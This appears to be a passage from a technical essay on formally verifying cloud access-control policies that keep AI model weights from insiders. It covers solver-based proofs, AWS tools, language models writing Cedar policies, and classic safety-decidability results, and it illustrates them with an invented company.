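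The backup needs a different rule. With three people who can fetch the file and two who can decrypt it, six pairs can restore the model. If Dina and Gita both resign, no pair can. The split-access rule then holds more securely than before, but the backup is useless. A sensible rule would require at least two people who can fetch the file and two who can decrypt it, so that the company can still restore the model after losing any one of them.

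### Stedi's proof about customer data

The closest documented case to a proof of this kind comes from the software company Stedi, whose rule that no employee can access customers' data is very like "no human reads". Jeon and colleagues compare each role with a list of forbidden access, using two formulas:

- "forbidden and not role" is unsatisfiable if the role can do everything on the list.
- "forbidden and role" is unsatisfiable if the role can do nothing on the list.

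A role is "allowed" if it can do everything, "prohibited" if it can do nothing, and "inconclusive" if it can do only some things. Stedi's engineers look further into the inconclusive roles.

In one test, the list contained two actions, reading any stored file and writing any stored file. The engineers expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but the analyzer found an inconclusive role that could read every file and write none. That label is reasonable when the test covers both actions, but the role is still a complete breach of secrecy. A check on model weights should therefore test for reading alone and pass only the roles it proves to be prohibited.

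Stedi also had to deal with chains of roles, in which an employee might assume a role in one account, use it to assume another, and eventually reach a role in a customer's account that can read the data. Jeon and colleagues avoid searching for these chains by copying the organisation's policies into each customer's account and checking every role there. They treat any role that has access but doesn't belong to the customer as a risk, regardless of who can reach it. An AI developer could do the same in the account that holds its weights.

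The proof has two large gaps, since it ignores conditions and covers only identity-based policies. Ignoring a condition on an allow statement can only cause false alarms, but ignoring one on a deny statement makes the deny look broader than it is and can hide real access. The second gap is worse for model weights because bucket and key policies are resource-based. Jeon and colleagues conclude that customers can be assured nobody else can access their data. The method doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they acknowledge that a resource can be shared with outside identities. They expected no difficulty in adding resource-based policies later.

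Speed was less of a problem. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks finished within 58 milliseconds and 90% within 265, while the slowest took almost 13 seconds. Other cases had taken a minute or more.

### Published standards and developers' commitments

From SL3 upwards, the benchmark in RAND's report denies even authorised users direct read access to any copy of the weights. They may work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the benchmark also calls for several people to approve sensitive interactions. This is close to "no human reads" under the broad definition of reading. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the report disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought a cut to that level unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

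Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026), named after the highest of RAND's security levels, calls for dual authorization, especially for operations involving protected models or their keys. It proposes two ways to enforce this: approval workflows, which correspond to "approved reads only", and cryptographic methods that divide a secret between people, which correspond to split access. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian from the highest of five vetting levels. A rule that only counts people can't express this last requirement, so it needs something like Wang and Li's richer rules.

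The standard builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, which suggests rotating dual-authorization duties to reduce collusion. Rotation makes sense for approvers but is dangerous for people who hold parts of a secret. Someone who holds one part in spring and the other in autumn could end up with both, much as Asha did, unless the company changes the secret at each rotation.

The standard also places systems with direct access to the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may program interactively. This deals with routes to the weights that access policies don't control. Current practice is a long way from this, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best practices of leading AI developers don't reach SL5.

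Anthropic has made the most specific commitment of this kind among developers. In May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models at the time, including two-party authorization for access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, which could help even if an access rule failed. Anthropic also said it might change these measures as it learned more.

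METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Eleven of them cover the security of model weights. The most concrete statements about access are:

| Developer | Who may have access to the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | Members of the correct permission groups, who must sign in with hardware tokens |
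| Microsoft | For high-risk models, mainly core research, safety and security teams |
| Meta | A core research team for high-risk models, and a small number of experts for critical ones |
| NVIDIA | Essential personnel, at first, for models that show frontier capabilities |
| Cohere | Staff with role-based and temporary access, under tighter limits for unreleased weights |

These statements usefully limit how many people have access, but none would stop an authorised employee acting alone from reading the weights. Google DeepMind's policy refers to security levels in line with RAND's and recommends the third level for a model that substantially accelerates AI development. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by insiders. The passage METR quotes sets no rule about who may read them.

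No AI developer appears to have reported a proof of any of the four rules for its own weights, and none of the passages on weight security that METR quotes mentions one. Amazon looks best placed to produce such a proof, because it protects its model data with permission groups and keys in its own key management service, and one of its security teams already uses automated reasoning to check who can reach sensitive customer data. It may well do the same for its models without having said so.

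## Writing the specification and finding mistakes in it

Every proof described so far starts from a rule that somebody wrote, such as the reference policy for the weights key. AWS's engineers concluded that most of their customers would never write one. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, explains that a user has to work out which criteria matter, express them as queries to Zelkova and interpret the results. The user gets a yes or a no, which doesn't show whether the rule was the right one.

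AWS therefore reversed the order of the work. Its tool first describes who has access in a set of statements called findings, and a person then judges whether each finding is acceptable. IAM Access Analyzer has used this method since December 2019.

### Describing a policy before judging it

The paper's example is a policy with three statements:

- Allow requests from the private networks vpc-a and vpc-b.
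- Allow requests from the organisation o-2.
- Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from the organisation o-1.

The method, stratified predicate abstraction, starts by collecting the constants that the policy mentions. This gives three cases for the network and three for the organisation, and Zelkova can decide each of the nine combinations with one query:

| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
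| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Listing the five allowed combinations would be correct but clumsy, because the top row amounts to "the network is vpc-a". Real policies also have more fields, which multiply the combinations. So the algorithm starts with the broadest description and narrows it only where it must:

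1. It starts with "any network, any organisation" and checks whether the policy allows a request that no narrower description would cover, meaning one from another network and another organisation. The policy allows no such request, so the algorithm tries four narrower descriptions: vpc-a, vpc-b, o-1 and o-2, each with the other field left open.
2. The policy allows requests from vpc-a by other organisations, so "the network is vpc-a" becomes a finding. "The organisation is o-2" becomes one for the same kind of reason. The descriptions for vpc-b and o-1 fail the test, so the algorithm narrows them further.
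3. Only vpc-b combined with o-1 is left, because the two findings already cover the other combinations. The policy allows it, and it becomes the third finding.

Six queries thus produce three findings that together cover every request the policy allows, so a person who accepts all three has considered all the access it grants. On 165 of the more complicated policies in use at AWS, the algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding, with one exception. For 85% of these policies, it produced at most half the possible number of findings.

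The findings are approximate. For example, the finding "The organisation is o-2" also covers requests from o-2 through vpc-b, which the policy denies. An exact finding would need an "unless" clause, and AWS gave up that precision to keep the findings easy to read.

This can hide an edit. Suppose somebody changes the deny statement to exempt o-2 as well as o-1. The policy now allows requests from o-2 through vpc-b, but the algorithm returns the same three findings as before, so a reviewer sees nothing new. Checking the formula "new and not old" would reveal the change, because the formula is satisfiable. A company could turn its accepted findings into a reference policy, which is much easier than writing one from scratch, but a check against that policy would miss the same edit.

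The paper's evaluation measures speed and length, not how well people judge what they read. A busy administrator at the invented company might see that the researcher role can read the bucket, remember the evaluation reports, and mark the finding as intended. That would be correct today, but it doesn't establish what access the researchers should never have.

### The ready-made definition of "public"

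Another way to spare customers the work is to write one rule that suits nearly all of them. AWS did this with Block Public Access, a feature that rejects bucket policies open to the public. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains that the check treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values of certain fields, such as a principal, an account, a private network or a set of address ranges. For example, a policy that limits access to networks matching `vpc-*` still counts as public, but one that limits access to `vpc-91237329` doesn't.

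Each field on the list identifies something a customer can trust because somebody owns and controls it, such as an account. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* contrasts this with first names. Nobody controls the name "Andrew", so a policy that admits every Andrew is public. Another example in the post looks very strict, since the user must be called Alice, belong to the finance department, use a second factor and connect from one particular private address. It is still public, because any stranger can create a user called Alice in their own account and meet the other conditions. By contrast, a policy that admits an entire organisation, perhaps hundreds of thousands of users and roles, isn't public.

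*Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea as a property called Trust Safety. The tool it describes computes the part of the policy that untrusted principals could use. It can usually determine whether the policy satisfies this property from the text of that part, without a solver, which helps when it has to check millions of policies a day.

The definition needs no input from the customer because it uses the policy itself to determine whom the customer trusts. For the same reason, it doesn't help against insiders. If Freya adds the researcher role to the key policy, the check treats researchers as trusted because the policy now includes them. If she opens the bucket to everyone in the company's organisation, the bucket's policy still doesn't count as public.

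The same definition of a stranger works for every customer, but only the company knows that its trainer role may read the weights and its researcher role may not. Someone at the company has to write that rule down, because even a better general definition could not include it.

### Floors and ceilings

A usable specification has two halves. A ceiling is the most access that a policy may grant, and a floor is access that it must grant. The reference policy for the weights key was a ceiling, and the requirement that the server role can always load the model was a floor. In the notation used for comparing versions, the specification is

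floor ≤ policy ≤ ceiling

and the solver checks each half in the same way as it compares two versions of a policy.

For decryption with the weights key, the floor might be the server role on the company's own network, and the ceiling might be the trainer and server roles from anywhere. The policy's author can then decide whether the trainer role has access this month. If the floor and ceiling are equal, the policy must allow exactly those requests. If some request is in the floor but outside the ceiling, no policy can satisfy both, so it makes sense to check whether any request matches "floor and not ceiling" before anyone starts writing the policy.

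### Letting a language model write the policy

When a policy has to stay between a floor and a ceiling, it matters much less who writes it, and several groups now use language models to do so. Much of this work uses Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules, and a matching forbid rule always overrides any permit rule. Each application has a schema that declares the types of user, resource and action its policies can mention. Cedar comes with a compiler that turns policies into SMT formulas.

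*RAISE* (2026) reports that writing a correct policy in a single attempt is hard even for frontier models. It trains a small open model to do better, rewarding each policy that passes a set of floors and ceilings. A mistake in a floor or ceiling would affect both the model's training and the check on the policies it writes.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, take a different approach and build a system around an existing model. Their running example is a musician who shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and fans may stream a track once it is out. AutoCedar handles such a document in stages:

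1. A language model proposes the schema, one small declaration at a time.
2. It maps each sentence to the requests that the sentence affects, and writes the sentence as a short Cedar condition.
3. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
4. AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved pieces and fixes them.
5. The language model writes the policy, and Cedar's tools check it against the floors and ceilings.

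When a check fails, the model gets the counterexample and an instruction to tighten the policy if a ceiling failed or loosen it if a floor failed. Vatsa and colleagues show this by deleting the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returns a counterexample in which a producer downloads an embargoed track, and the message to the model begins with a statement that the policy is too permissive. The model can't change the target, and AutoCedar returns no policy after 20 failed attempts.

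With either of two models, the system met the target on all 221 tasks in its authors' benchmark. It took fewer than three attempts on average and cost less than five cents a task. These tasks came with a schema, floors and ceilings already written, so the result shows only that a model can meet a fixed target with a solver's help. In a test on 100 of the tasks, a single attempt without the target succeeded on 85. The solver's raw feedback raised this to 94, and the added directions raised it to 100.

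Whether AutoCedar sets the right target is a harder matter. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 cases, each with a written requirement and a correct "gold" policy that the system never saw. The same model, GPT-6-Luna, worked with AutoCedar and without it:

| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies equivalent to the gold policy | 178 of 200 (89.0%) | 132 of 200 (66.0%) |
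| Derived requests that the schema could express | 270 of 316 | 253 of 316 |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

The derived requests come from a separate experiment on requirements documents for course registration, conference management and health care, where each method also had to write its own schema. Most of the gap on these requests comes from the health-care document. Direct generation decided only 51 of its 189 expressible requests correctly, because the actions in its schema were too broad to capture important distinctions. On the other two documents, it decided 58 of 64 correctly. AutoCedar's figure also leaves out the 46 requests that its schema couldn't express.

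Of the 200 AutoCedar runs, 22 failed. Three didn't finish, and the other 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because the specification was wrong. In 17 of those, a floor included requests that the gold policy denies, so the system had proved that its policy granted access it should have refused. The same kind of error in a rule about model weights would allow unauthorized access to them under a policy that had passed verification. Such errors may well be more common in practice than in this test, because a language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most companies' documents.

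### What a reviewer can miss

AutoCedar's guarantee depends on its reviewer, and the most dangerous mistakes are in the schema. For example, a schema for the sentence "Band members may download any track" could give each user a role, with "band member" as a possible value. The condition then becomes "the user's role is band member", which is true of a member of any band. The correct schema links each track to its album, each album to its band and each band to its members. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can catch the wrong choice, because all the checks use the schema's vocabulary.

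In the published run, the model chose the correct schema for the band but wrote the producer's condition as "the user is a producer", and the reviewer, also a model, approved it. Any producer of any album could therefore download the tracks. This appears to repeat the band mistake, in a document of only six sentences. Vatsa and colleagues use the condition to show how AutoCedar handles a later correction, and they don't describe it as an error.

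An AI developer could easily do the same. If the invented company trained a second model, the sentence "trainers may read the weights" could let the people training either model read both models' weights.

The specification can also have gaps, because AutoCedar builds floors and ceilings only for actions that the document allows or restricts. If the company's document never mentions copying a disk, a policy that lets everyone copy the disk that holds the weights would pass.

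Human reviewers might do better than the models, or they might start approving small conditions without reading them after seeing many. The paper doesn't test this. In its user study, 14 people compared finished policies and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, but none of them reviewed a target.

### Restrictions that claim too much or exclude nothing

People also make mistakes when they turn a written restriction into a formal one by hand. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) measured this for deny rules that a small trusted program enforces before anything else decides. It used five public policies that have both a prose description and formal rules. One of the two authors and three Claude models, working separately, read only the prose and wrote a deny rule for each prohibition they found. The study then checked every deny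 rule against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy.

Many of the deny rules were over-strong, meaning that they blocked requests that the policy grants. The figures below cover sentences that state an explicit restriction, such as "only X may do Y":

| Who wrote the deny rules | Over-strong rules |
| --- | --- |
| One of the authors | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) |
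| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) |

A typical sentence reads "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices." Everyone who formalised it wrote a deny rule that blocked the auditors, whom a different rule allows to read invoices. The deny rule applied everywhere, although the word "only" applied to just one part of the document. Other rules granted 97% of the requests that such deny rules wrongly blocked. If a company had enforced the four sets of deny rules without checking them, it would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access that the two affected policies grant.

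A deny rule that wrongly blocks 400 requests out of 600,000 has about an even chance of passing a test with 1,000 random requests.

The opposite mistake is a vacuous rule, which applies to no request. Of 113 deny rules that the Claude models wrote, 12 were vacuous. One sentence in the prose restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered, so a faithful translation excluded nobody. Using the prose's informal names instead of the system's own names can also make a rule vacuous. Six rules deliberately written this way all passed the check for over-strong rules, because a rule that applies to no request can't block one by mistake.

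These rates come from a small base, since only two of the five policies contain explicit restrictions. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati say their counts aren't an estimate of how common the problem is. They also treat the formal policy as correct whenever it conflicts with a deny rule. That is reasonable for a measurement, but a company can't always assume it, so when the solver finds a conflict, a person has to decide which side is wrong. If a rule denies decryption to everyone except the trainer and server roles, and some policy grants it to researchers, the policy is probably what needs fixing.

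For model weights, vacuous rules are more dangerous than over-strong ones. A vacuous rule doesn't block anyone's work as an over-strong rule does, so nobody complains about it. Suppose the company replaces its weights key and deletes the old one, but the rule still names the old key. Nobody can decrypt anything with a deleted key, so the rule holds in every later state, no matter who can read the weights.

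### Testing a rule

A company can test a rule much as programmers test code, by running it on cases with known answers. *Vacuity in testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) describes two versions of this for specifications in general. One is to change the specification and check whether the system still satisfies it. If it does, some part of the original specification had no effect. The other is to change the system and check whether it still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification doesn't cover the part that changed.

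Applied to the rule that only the trainer and server roles may decrypt with the weights key, this gives three tests:

| Test | What to check | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the rule vacuous? | The current policy, with the rule's two exceptions removed | Fail, with the trainer or server role as the counterexample | The rule names the wrong key or action |
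| Does a known-bad policy fail? | The current policy plus decryption for the researcher role | Fail | The rule misses real access |
| Does a known-good policy pass? | The current policy plus permission for the researcher role to read the key's description | Pass | The rule is over-strong |

"Nobody reads" was unworkable as a rule, but it is a useful vacuity test. The running product has to decrypt the weights, so if the solver reports that nobody can decrypt with the key named in the rule, the rule must be about the wrong key.

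The company should keep a collection of known-bad policies, with at least one for each route to the weights and each trap in the policy language: decryption with a second factor, a negated condition on a missing key, a copy of the disk. Hwang similarly proposes measuring the quality of a property by the faults it can detect. A program can generate many more candidates by altering the current policy, but someone then has to check which ones are actually bad. A bad policy that passes shows a specific gap in the specification. If the policy that exposes the disk passes, for instance, the definition of reading the weights needs another term.

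Good policies are easier to collect because the company can use past versions it still considers correct. Together with the floors, these policies catch a rule so strict that people would soon look for ways around it.

These tests find only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant, so they can't prove that a rule is right. Each takes only a few solver queries, so the company should repeat them whenever it replaces a key, renames a role or moves the weights, and whenever an authorized person edits the rule. In the replaced-key example, the vacuity test would have passed in February and failed in March, even though nobody had edited the rule.

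## Principals who can change permissions

A solver can prove that the invented company's key policy lets only the trainer and server roles decrypt the weights. Emeka, in the administrator role, can't decrypt them, so he passes this check. But he can also rewrite the key policy, and the proof covers only the current version. Proving that he can never gain access to the weights requires a different kind of analysis, which considers every state that somebody could bring about from the current one.

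### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave the stronger property a formal definition. Their access matrix has a row for each subject (roughly, a principal) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. For the weights key, it looks like this:

| Subject | Rights over the weights key |
| --- | --- |
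| Trainer | Decrypt |
| Server | Decrypt |
| Researcher | None |
| Administrator | Edit |

The matrix changes only through a fixed list of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a series of primitive operations. There are six of these: enter a right into a cell, delete a right, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. The administrator's power over the key would be one such command, with a for the person's role, r for the role that gains access and k for the key:

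if edit is in cell (a, k), then enter decrypt into cell (r, k)

The safety problem is to decide whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that doesn't have it. Here one command is enough, since Emeka can give decryption to the researcher role or to his own. That answer is correct but not very useful, because it holds for almost any system with an administrator. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first deleting the "reliable" subjects, meaning those who could pass on the right but whom the owner trusts not to. Without the administrator's row, nobody can run the command, and the matrix is safe for decryption. The key's secrecy therefore depends only on Emeka and Freya, provided the commands describe every way to change access. This result doesn't protect the key if one of them makes a mistake or loses a laptop.

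### Why no algorithm decides every case

The general safety problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can take any matrix and any list of commands and always give the right answer. The proof uses a matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of moves. Harrison and colleagues translate it as follows:

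1. Each tape cell that the machine has used becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject where the head is.
4. Each move in the machine's table becomes a command, or two if the head moves right.

The move "in state q, reading X, write Y, change to state p and go left" becomes a command that applies when a subject s owns a subject s′ and s′ has the rights q and X over itself. The command deletes q and X, gives s′ the right Y over itself and gives s the right p over itself. If the head moves right past the last cell, the command for that move creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix reproduces the machine's moves one by one. The right that represents the machine's final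 state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it reaches its final state, so none can decide safety for every system.

Imitating a Turing machine requires an unlimited supply of new subjects to serve as tape. If no command can create anything, safety becomes decidable, though PSPACE-complete. Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, and is then NP-complete when the commands are part of the input. Harrison and colleagues didn't find the one-operation restriction very realistic, since even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations.

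Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the proof for single-operation commands wrongly ignored deletions. Suppose Freya removes the server role's right to decrypt and then restores it. Restoring the right is a leak under the 1976 definition, and it can't happen without the removal. They repaired the proof, and the result stands. They prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, which is also undecidable in general.

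Their version avoids the false alarm about the server role, but it doesn't count a right that a single command enters and then removes. The 1976 definition includes such a right because data could move before the command removes it. A copy of the weights remains after the right to read them has gone, so the company should count any new access, however brief.

### How many people must cooperate

Later researchers looked for systems with simpler rules. The take-grant model represents subjects and objects as points in a graph, joined by arrows labelled with rights. It has four rules. A subject with the "take" right over something can take any right that thing has. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new points and remove rights that they hold. Although subjects can create any number of points, an algorithm can decide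 whether a right can reach a given point in time proportional to the size of the graph.

In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) also calculates the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to move. Suppose Emeka can take rights from the trainer role and grant rights to a project account, and Dina can take rights from that account. For Dina to get the trainer role's right to decrypt, Emeka must take it and grant it to the account, and Dina must then take it from the account, so the number is two. Emeka can get the right by taking it himself, so for him the number is one.

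The rule "no single person can come to read the weights" requires this number to be at least two for everybody. To find it, Snyder builds a second graph that joins every pair of subjects who can pass rights between them directly, and counts the subjects on the shortest path. The number of steps needed to build this graph grows with the square of the number of subjects, which is practical for a company with a few thousand identities. The model has no conditions or deny statements, so it can't represent AWS policies exactly.

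### Administrators who assign roles

Administrative role-based access control is closer to how companies work. Its rules specify which administrators can give a user a role, which roles the user must or must not already have, and who can take a role away. Jha, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, ask whether an invariant survives every change that untrusted principals could make. In their example, a bank forbids anyone to be both a cashier and a loan officer. Carl can move from cashier to loan officer only if Andy removes him from the first role, Alice makes him an ordinary employee, and Adam gives him the new role. If any one of the three is trustworthy, that person can prevent the move by refusing.

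The problem is hard because the order of changes matters. If some roles exclude others, a user may have to lose a role to gain a second one, use that to gain a third, and then regain the first. Reaching a forbidden state can take exponentially many changes. *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011) connects such questions to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal. If nobody can take a role away, a user can gain each role only once, so the sequence is short, but there may be very many sequences to try. If no role excludes another and no rule requires a user to lack a role, losing a role never helps, and the problem becomes easy.

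| System | Restriction | Difficulty of deciding safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access matrix | None | Undecidable |
| Access matrix | No creation | PSPACE-complete |
| Access matrix | One operation per command | NP-complete |
| Take-grant | The four rules only | Linear time |
| Role administration | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Role administration | Nobody can remove roles | NP-complete |
| Role administration | No exclusions and no "must not have" conditions | Linear time |

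These are worst cases. Jha and colleagues also tried realistic examples with NuSMV, a model checker. A model checker explores every state a system can reach and, if it finds a forbidden one, returns the steps that lead to it. In a system with 16 roles and 40 rules, NuSMV took 1.78 seconds to find a forbidden state that took at least 22 changes to reach. On a random system with 100 roles and 250 rules, it didn't finish within 30 minutes. After a preliminary step discarded rules that couldn't affect the answer, 20 remained and NuSMV finished in under a second. The hardest example had only 25 roles and 79 rules, but 57 of the rules remained after this step and the run took 73 seconds.

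Some studies use a model checker without covering sequences of changes. In *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023) used NuSMV to check three examples from Google Cloud's documentation. In one, Alice can publish to a single message topic, and they confirmed that she can't publish to the whole project that contains it. The model's only states are "grant" and "deny", so it can be used to check how a fixed set of policies passes permissions down from projects to resources, but not whether an administrator could change those policies.

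Jha and colleagues' model assumes that nobody can change who the administrators are, so the analysis only has to follow one user's roles. That assumption doesn't fit the invented company. The policy that controls who can assume the administrator role is an ordinary AWS policy that Emeka can edit, so he could make Dina an administrator. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato explain in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that without this assumption, the only previously known method was to track all users at once, which produces too many states for an effective tool.

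### Computing everything a person can reach

The company only needs an algorithm that works for its own system, and it can accept some false alarms. The check can therefore assume the worst case, in which a person uses every permission they can get and never loses one. The order of changes then doesn't matter, much as in the linear-time case for role administration.

The resulting algorithm computes a closure, which is the set of all identities that one person can end up using:

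1. Start with a set that contains only that person.
2. Add every role that a member of the set can assume or act through, for example by starting a job that runs with the role's permissions.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. Collect the permissions of everyone in the set and test the invariant on all of them together.

If a person can reach a role through a chain of other roles, step 2 adds the roles in the chain one by one, so the closure includes the last role as long as the list of links is complete. Every round except the last adds at least one role, so with 50 roles the algorithm stops after at most 51 rounds.

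Suppose the company lets the researcher role start evaluation jobs, and somebody configures these jobs to run under the trainer role because it already has the access they need. Starting from Dina, the algorithm gives:

| Round | Added to the set | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Dina | |
| 1 | Researcher | Dina can assume it |
| 2 | Trainer | The researcher role can start jobs that run under it |
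| 3 | Nothing | The trainer role leads to no other role |

The set can both fetch and decrypt the weights, so the invariant fails for Dina. The key policy still names only the trainer and server roles, and the researcher role still can't decrypt, so a query about the key policy or the researcher role would have found nothing wrong. Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms*, search for similar chains on AWS by treating them as paths in a graph. In their example, a developer reaches a production database through a second, more powerful role. Stedi's method of checking every role, regardless of who can reach it, is simpler but gives more false alarms.

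Step 4 tests the set as a whole because a person can combine permissions from different roles, as Bruno could with the encrypted backup. The same test can cause a false alarm for the main bucket, where a single role must have both permissions to download a file. The company can check whether two people could break a rule together by starting the algorithm with both of them in the set.

For Emeka, these four steps give the wrong answer. He can assume the administrator role, which leads to no other role and can neither fetch nor decrypt, so he passes. The algorithm needs two more rules for people who can edit policies:

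- If a member can change who may assume a role, add that role to the set.
- If a member can edit a policy, count every permission that the policy could grant, and ignore every deny statement that the member could remove.

The second rule resembles the preliminary step that Jha and colleagues use to discard rules. When a rule requires that a user not have some role, their method treats that requirement as an obstacle only if the user has the role and nobody can take it away. A deny statement is likewise an obstacle only to people who can't remove it.

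With these rules, Emeka's set contains all four roles, and the algorithm correctly finds that the invariant fails. New roles don't need separate treatment, because a role that Emeka creates can have only the permissions he can give it, and the algorithm has already counted those as his.

### Properties that survive every added rule

Zelkova and Margrave check a finished policy, so they must be run again after each edit. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) instead deals with future changes through robust properties, which hold for a policy and for every extension of it. An extension keeps all the existing rules and adds any number of new ones. There are infinitely many extensions, but Gheorghiu proves that checking whether a property is robust reduces to an ordinary proof search in a small logic programming language. The method has no implementation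 yet.

In the paper's main example, Alice, Bob or Carol will chair a conference, and the organisers want to verify before the appointment that the chair can't review a certain submission. They check each candidate against the rules. If Dave later joins the list, they only have to check Dave, because the earlier results still hold.

Prohibitions are harder, since a new rule can permit what no earlier rule did. "The researcher role cannot decrypt" may be true only because no statement allows it, and adding one that does would make it false. Gheorghiu therefore gives "not" a stronger meaning. A policy robustly forbids something if any extension that permits it would permit everything, a condition he calls policy corruption. In AWS, however, if Emeka adds a line that lets researchers decrypt, they can decrypt and nothing else changes. The robust prohibition would protect the weights only if something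 rejected corrupt extensions before they took effect.

The larger problem is the assumption that rules, once established, "are not retracted". People often delete statements, and the theorem doesn't apply to the resulting policy because it isn't an extension of the original. A proof that covered every possible addition would not have covered Emeka's cleanup, which gave researchers access to the weights by deleting a deny statement.

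For AWS policies, the useful part of the idea needs no special logic. An added allow statement can override an implicit deny but not an explicit one. The company therefore has good reason to add a statement to the key policy that denies decryption to everyone except the trainer and server roles, even though no statement currently allows anyone else to decrypt. Researchers would then remain unable to decrypt even if Freya carelessly added an allow statement somewhere in the account. The remaining risks are that somebody removes or narrows the deny, or gains access to one of the two exempt roles.

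### Which editing permissions the invariant must cover

The invariant has to include the permissions that could undo it. For the invented company, these are:

| Permission to change | What the change could do |
| --- | --- |
| The key policy or the key's grants | Allow decryption, or remove the deny |
| The bucket policy | Let another principal fetch the weights |
| Who can assume the trainer or server role | Put a person into an exempt role |
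| Who can start or alter jobs under those roles | Let a person act through an exempt role |
| Any cap or other policy with a deny that the proof relies on | Remove the deny |
| Access to the machines, disks and images that hold copies | Open a route that doesn't use the key |
| Who holds any of the permissions above | Give one of them to somebody else |

Write obtain(S) if the identities in the set S can get the weights between them, and change(S) if they have any permission in the table. The invariant for each person h, with closure C(h), is then

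not obtain(C(h)) and not change(C(h))

The last row of the table is easy to forget, but without it, Emeka could lose the right to edit the key policy and still be able to grant himself that right again.

Not every editing permission belongs on the list. Emeka can keep managing the researchers' access to their reports, as long as he can't use the same permission to let them start jobs under the trainer role. Permission to add only deny statements can't expose the weights, but it could take the product offline, so it belongs in the availability rule. The length of the list also depends on how the policies are designed. Under AWS's default key policy, anyone who could edit a role's own permissions might be able to grant decryption, so the company would have to list them all. Under the stricter key policy, it can leave most of them out.

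Emeka and Freya both currently fail the invariant. The company could name them as trusted exceptions, and the proof would then cover everyone else. Or it could take these permissions away from every person, including the two administrators. Somebody would still need to replace a key or correct a faulty policy, so the company would need a system that makes such edits on their behalf and rejects unsafe ones.

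## Checking every change before it takes effect

The gate is the system that makes edits on the administrators' behalf. In the invented company, it could be a small service with its own role, and only that role would have permission to change the key policy, the bucket policy and the other settings that could break the invariant. Emeka sends his proposed changes to the gate, which makes them only if they pass its check.

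Run on this company, the closure algorithm would fail everybody, since anyone who can send the gate a change can act through its role. The company can leave that link out only because the gate refuses unsafe changes. The argument that this is enough is an induction with six premises:

1. The invariant holds in the starting state.
2. The gate checks each proposed change against the full state that the change would produce.
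3. No change avoids the gate.
4. The model of the state covers everything that affects access.
5. Whenever the check reports that the invariant holds, it does hold.
6. The same control covers the rule, the checker and the gate itself.

If all six premises are true, the invariant holds in every state the system reaches. By premise 1, the starting state is safe. By premises 2 to 5, every later state comes from a change that the gate approved after correctly checking the whole new state. Premise 6 keeps the other premises true, because without it a later change could switch off the check on the next one.

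Establishing premise 1 requires one check of the whole state on the day the gate starts, and this check is easy to skip. AWS notes that when a customer configures S3 Block Public Access to reject public bucket policies, the setting doesn't affect existing policies, so a bucket that was already public can stay public. Premises 4 and 5 depend on the quality of the model and the solver, while premises 2, 3 and 6 depend mostly on where the company puts the check and who can bypass it.

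### Changes that don't edit a policy

The full state includes much more than the policy text. For example, it includes tags, which are labels on resources or identities. In AWS's sample policy for starting and stopping virtual machines, a tag names each machine's owner, so anyone who can edit that tag can change who is allowed to start and stop the machine without editing the policy.
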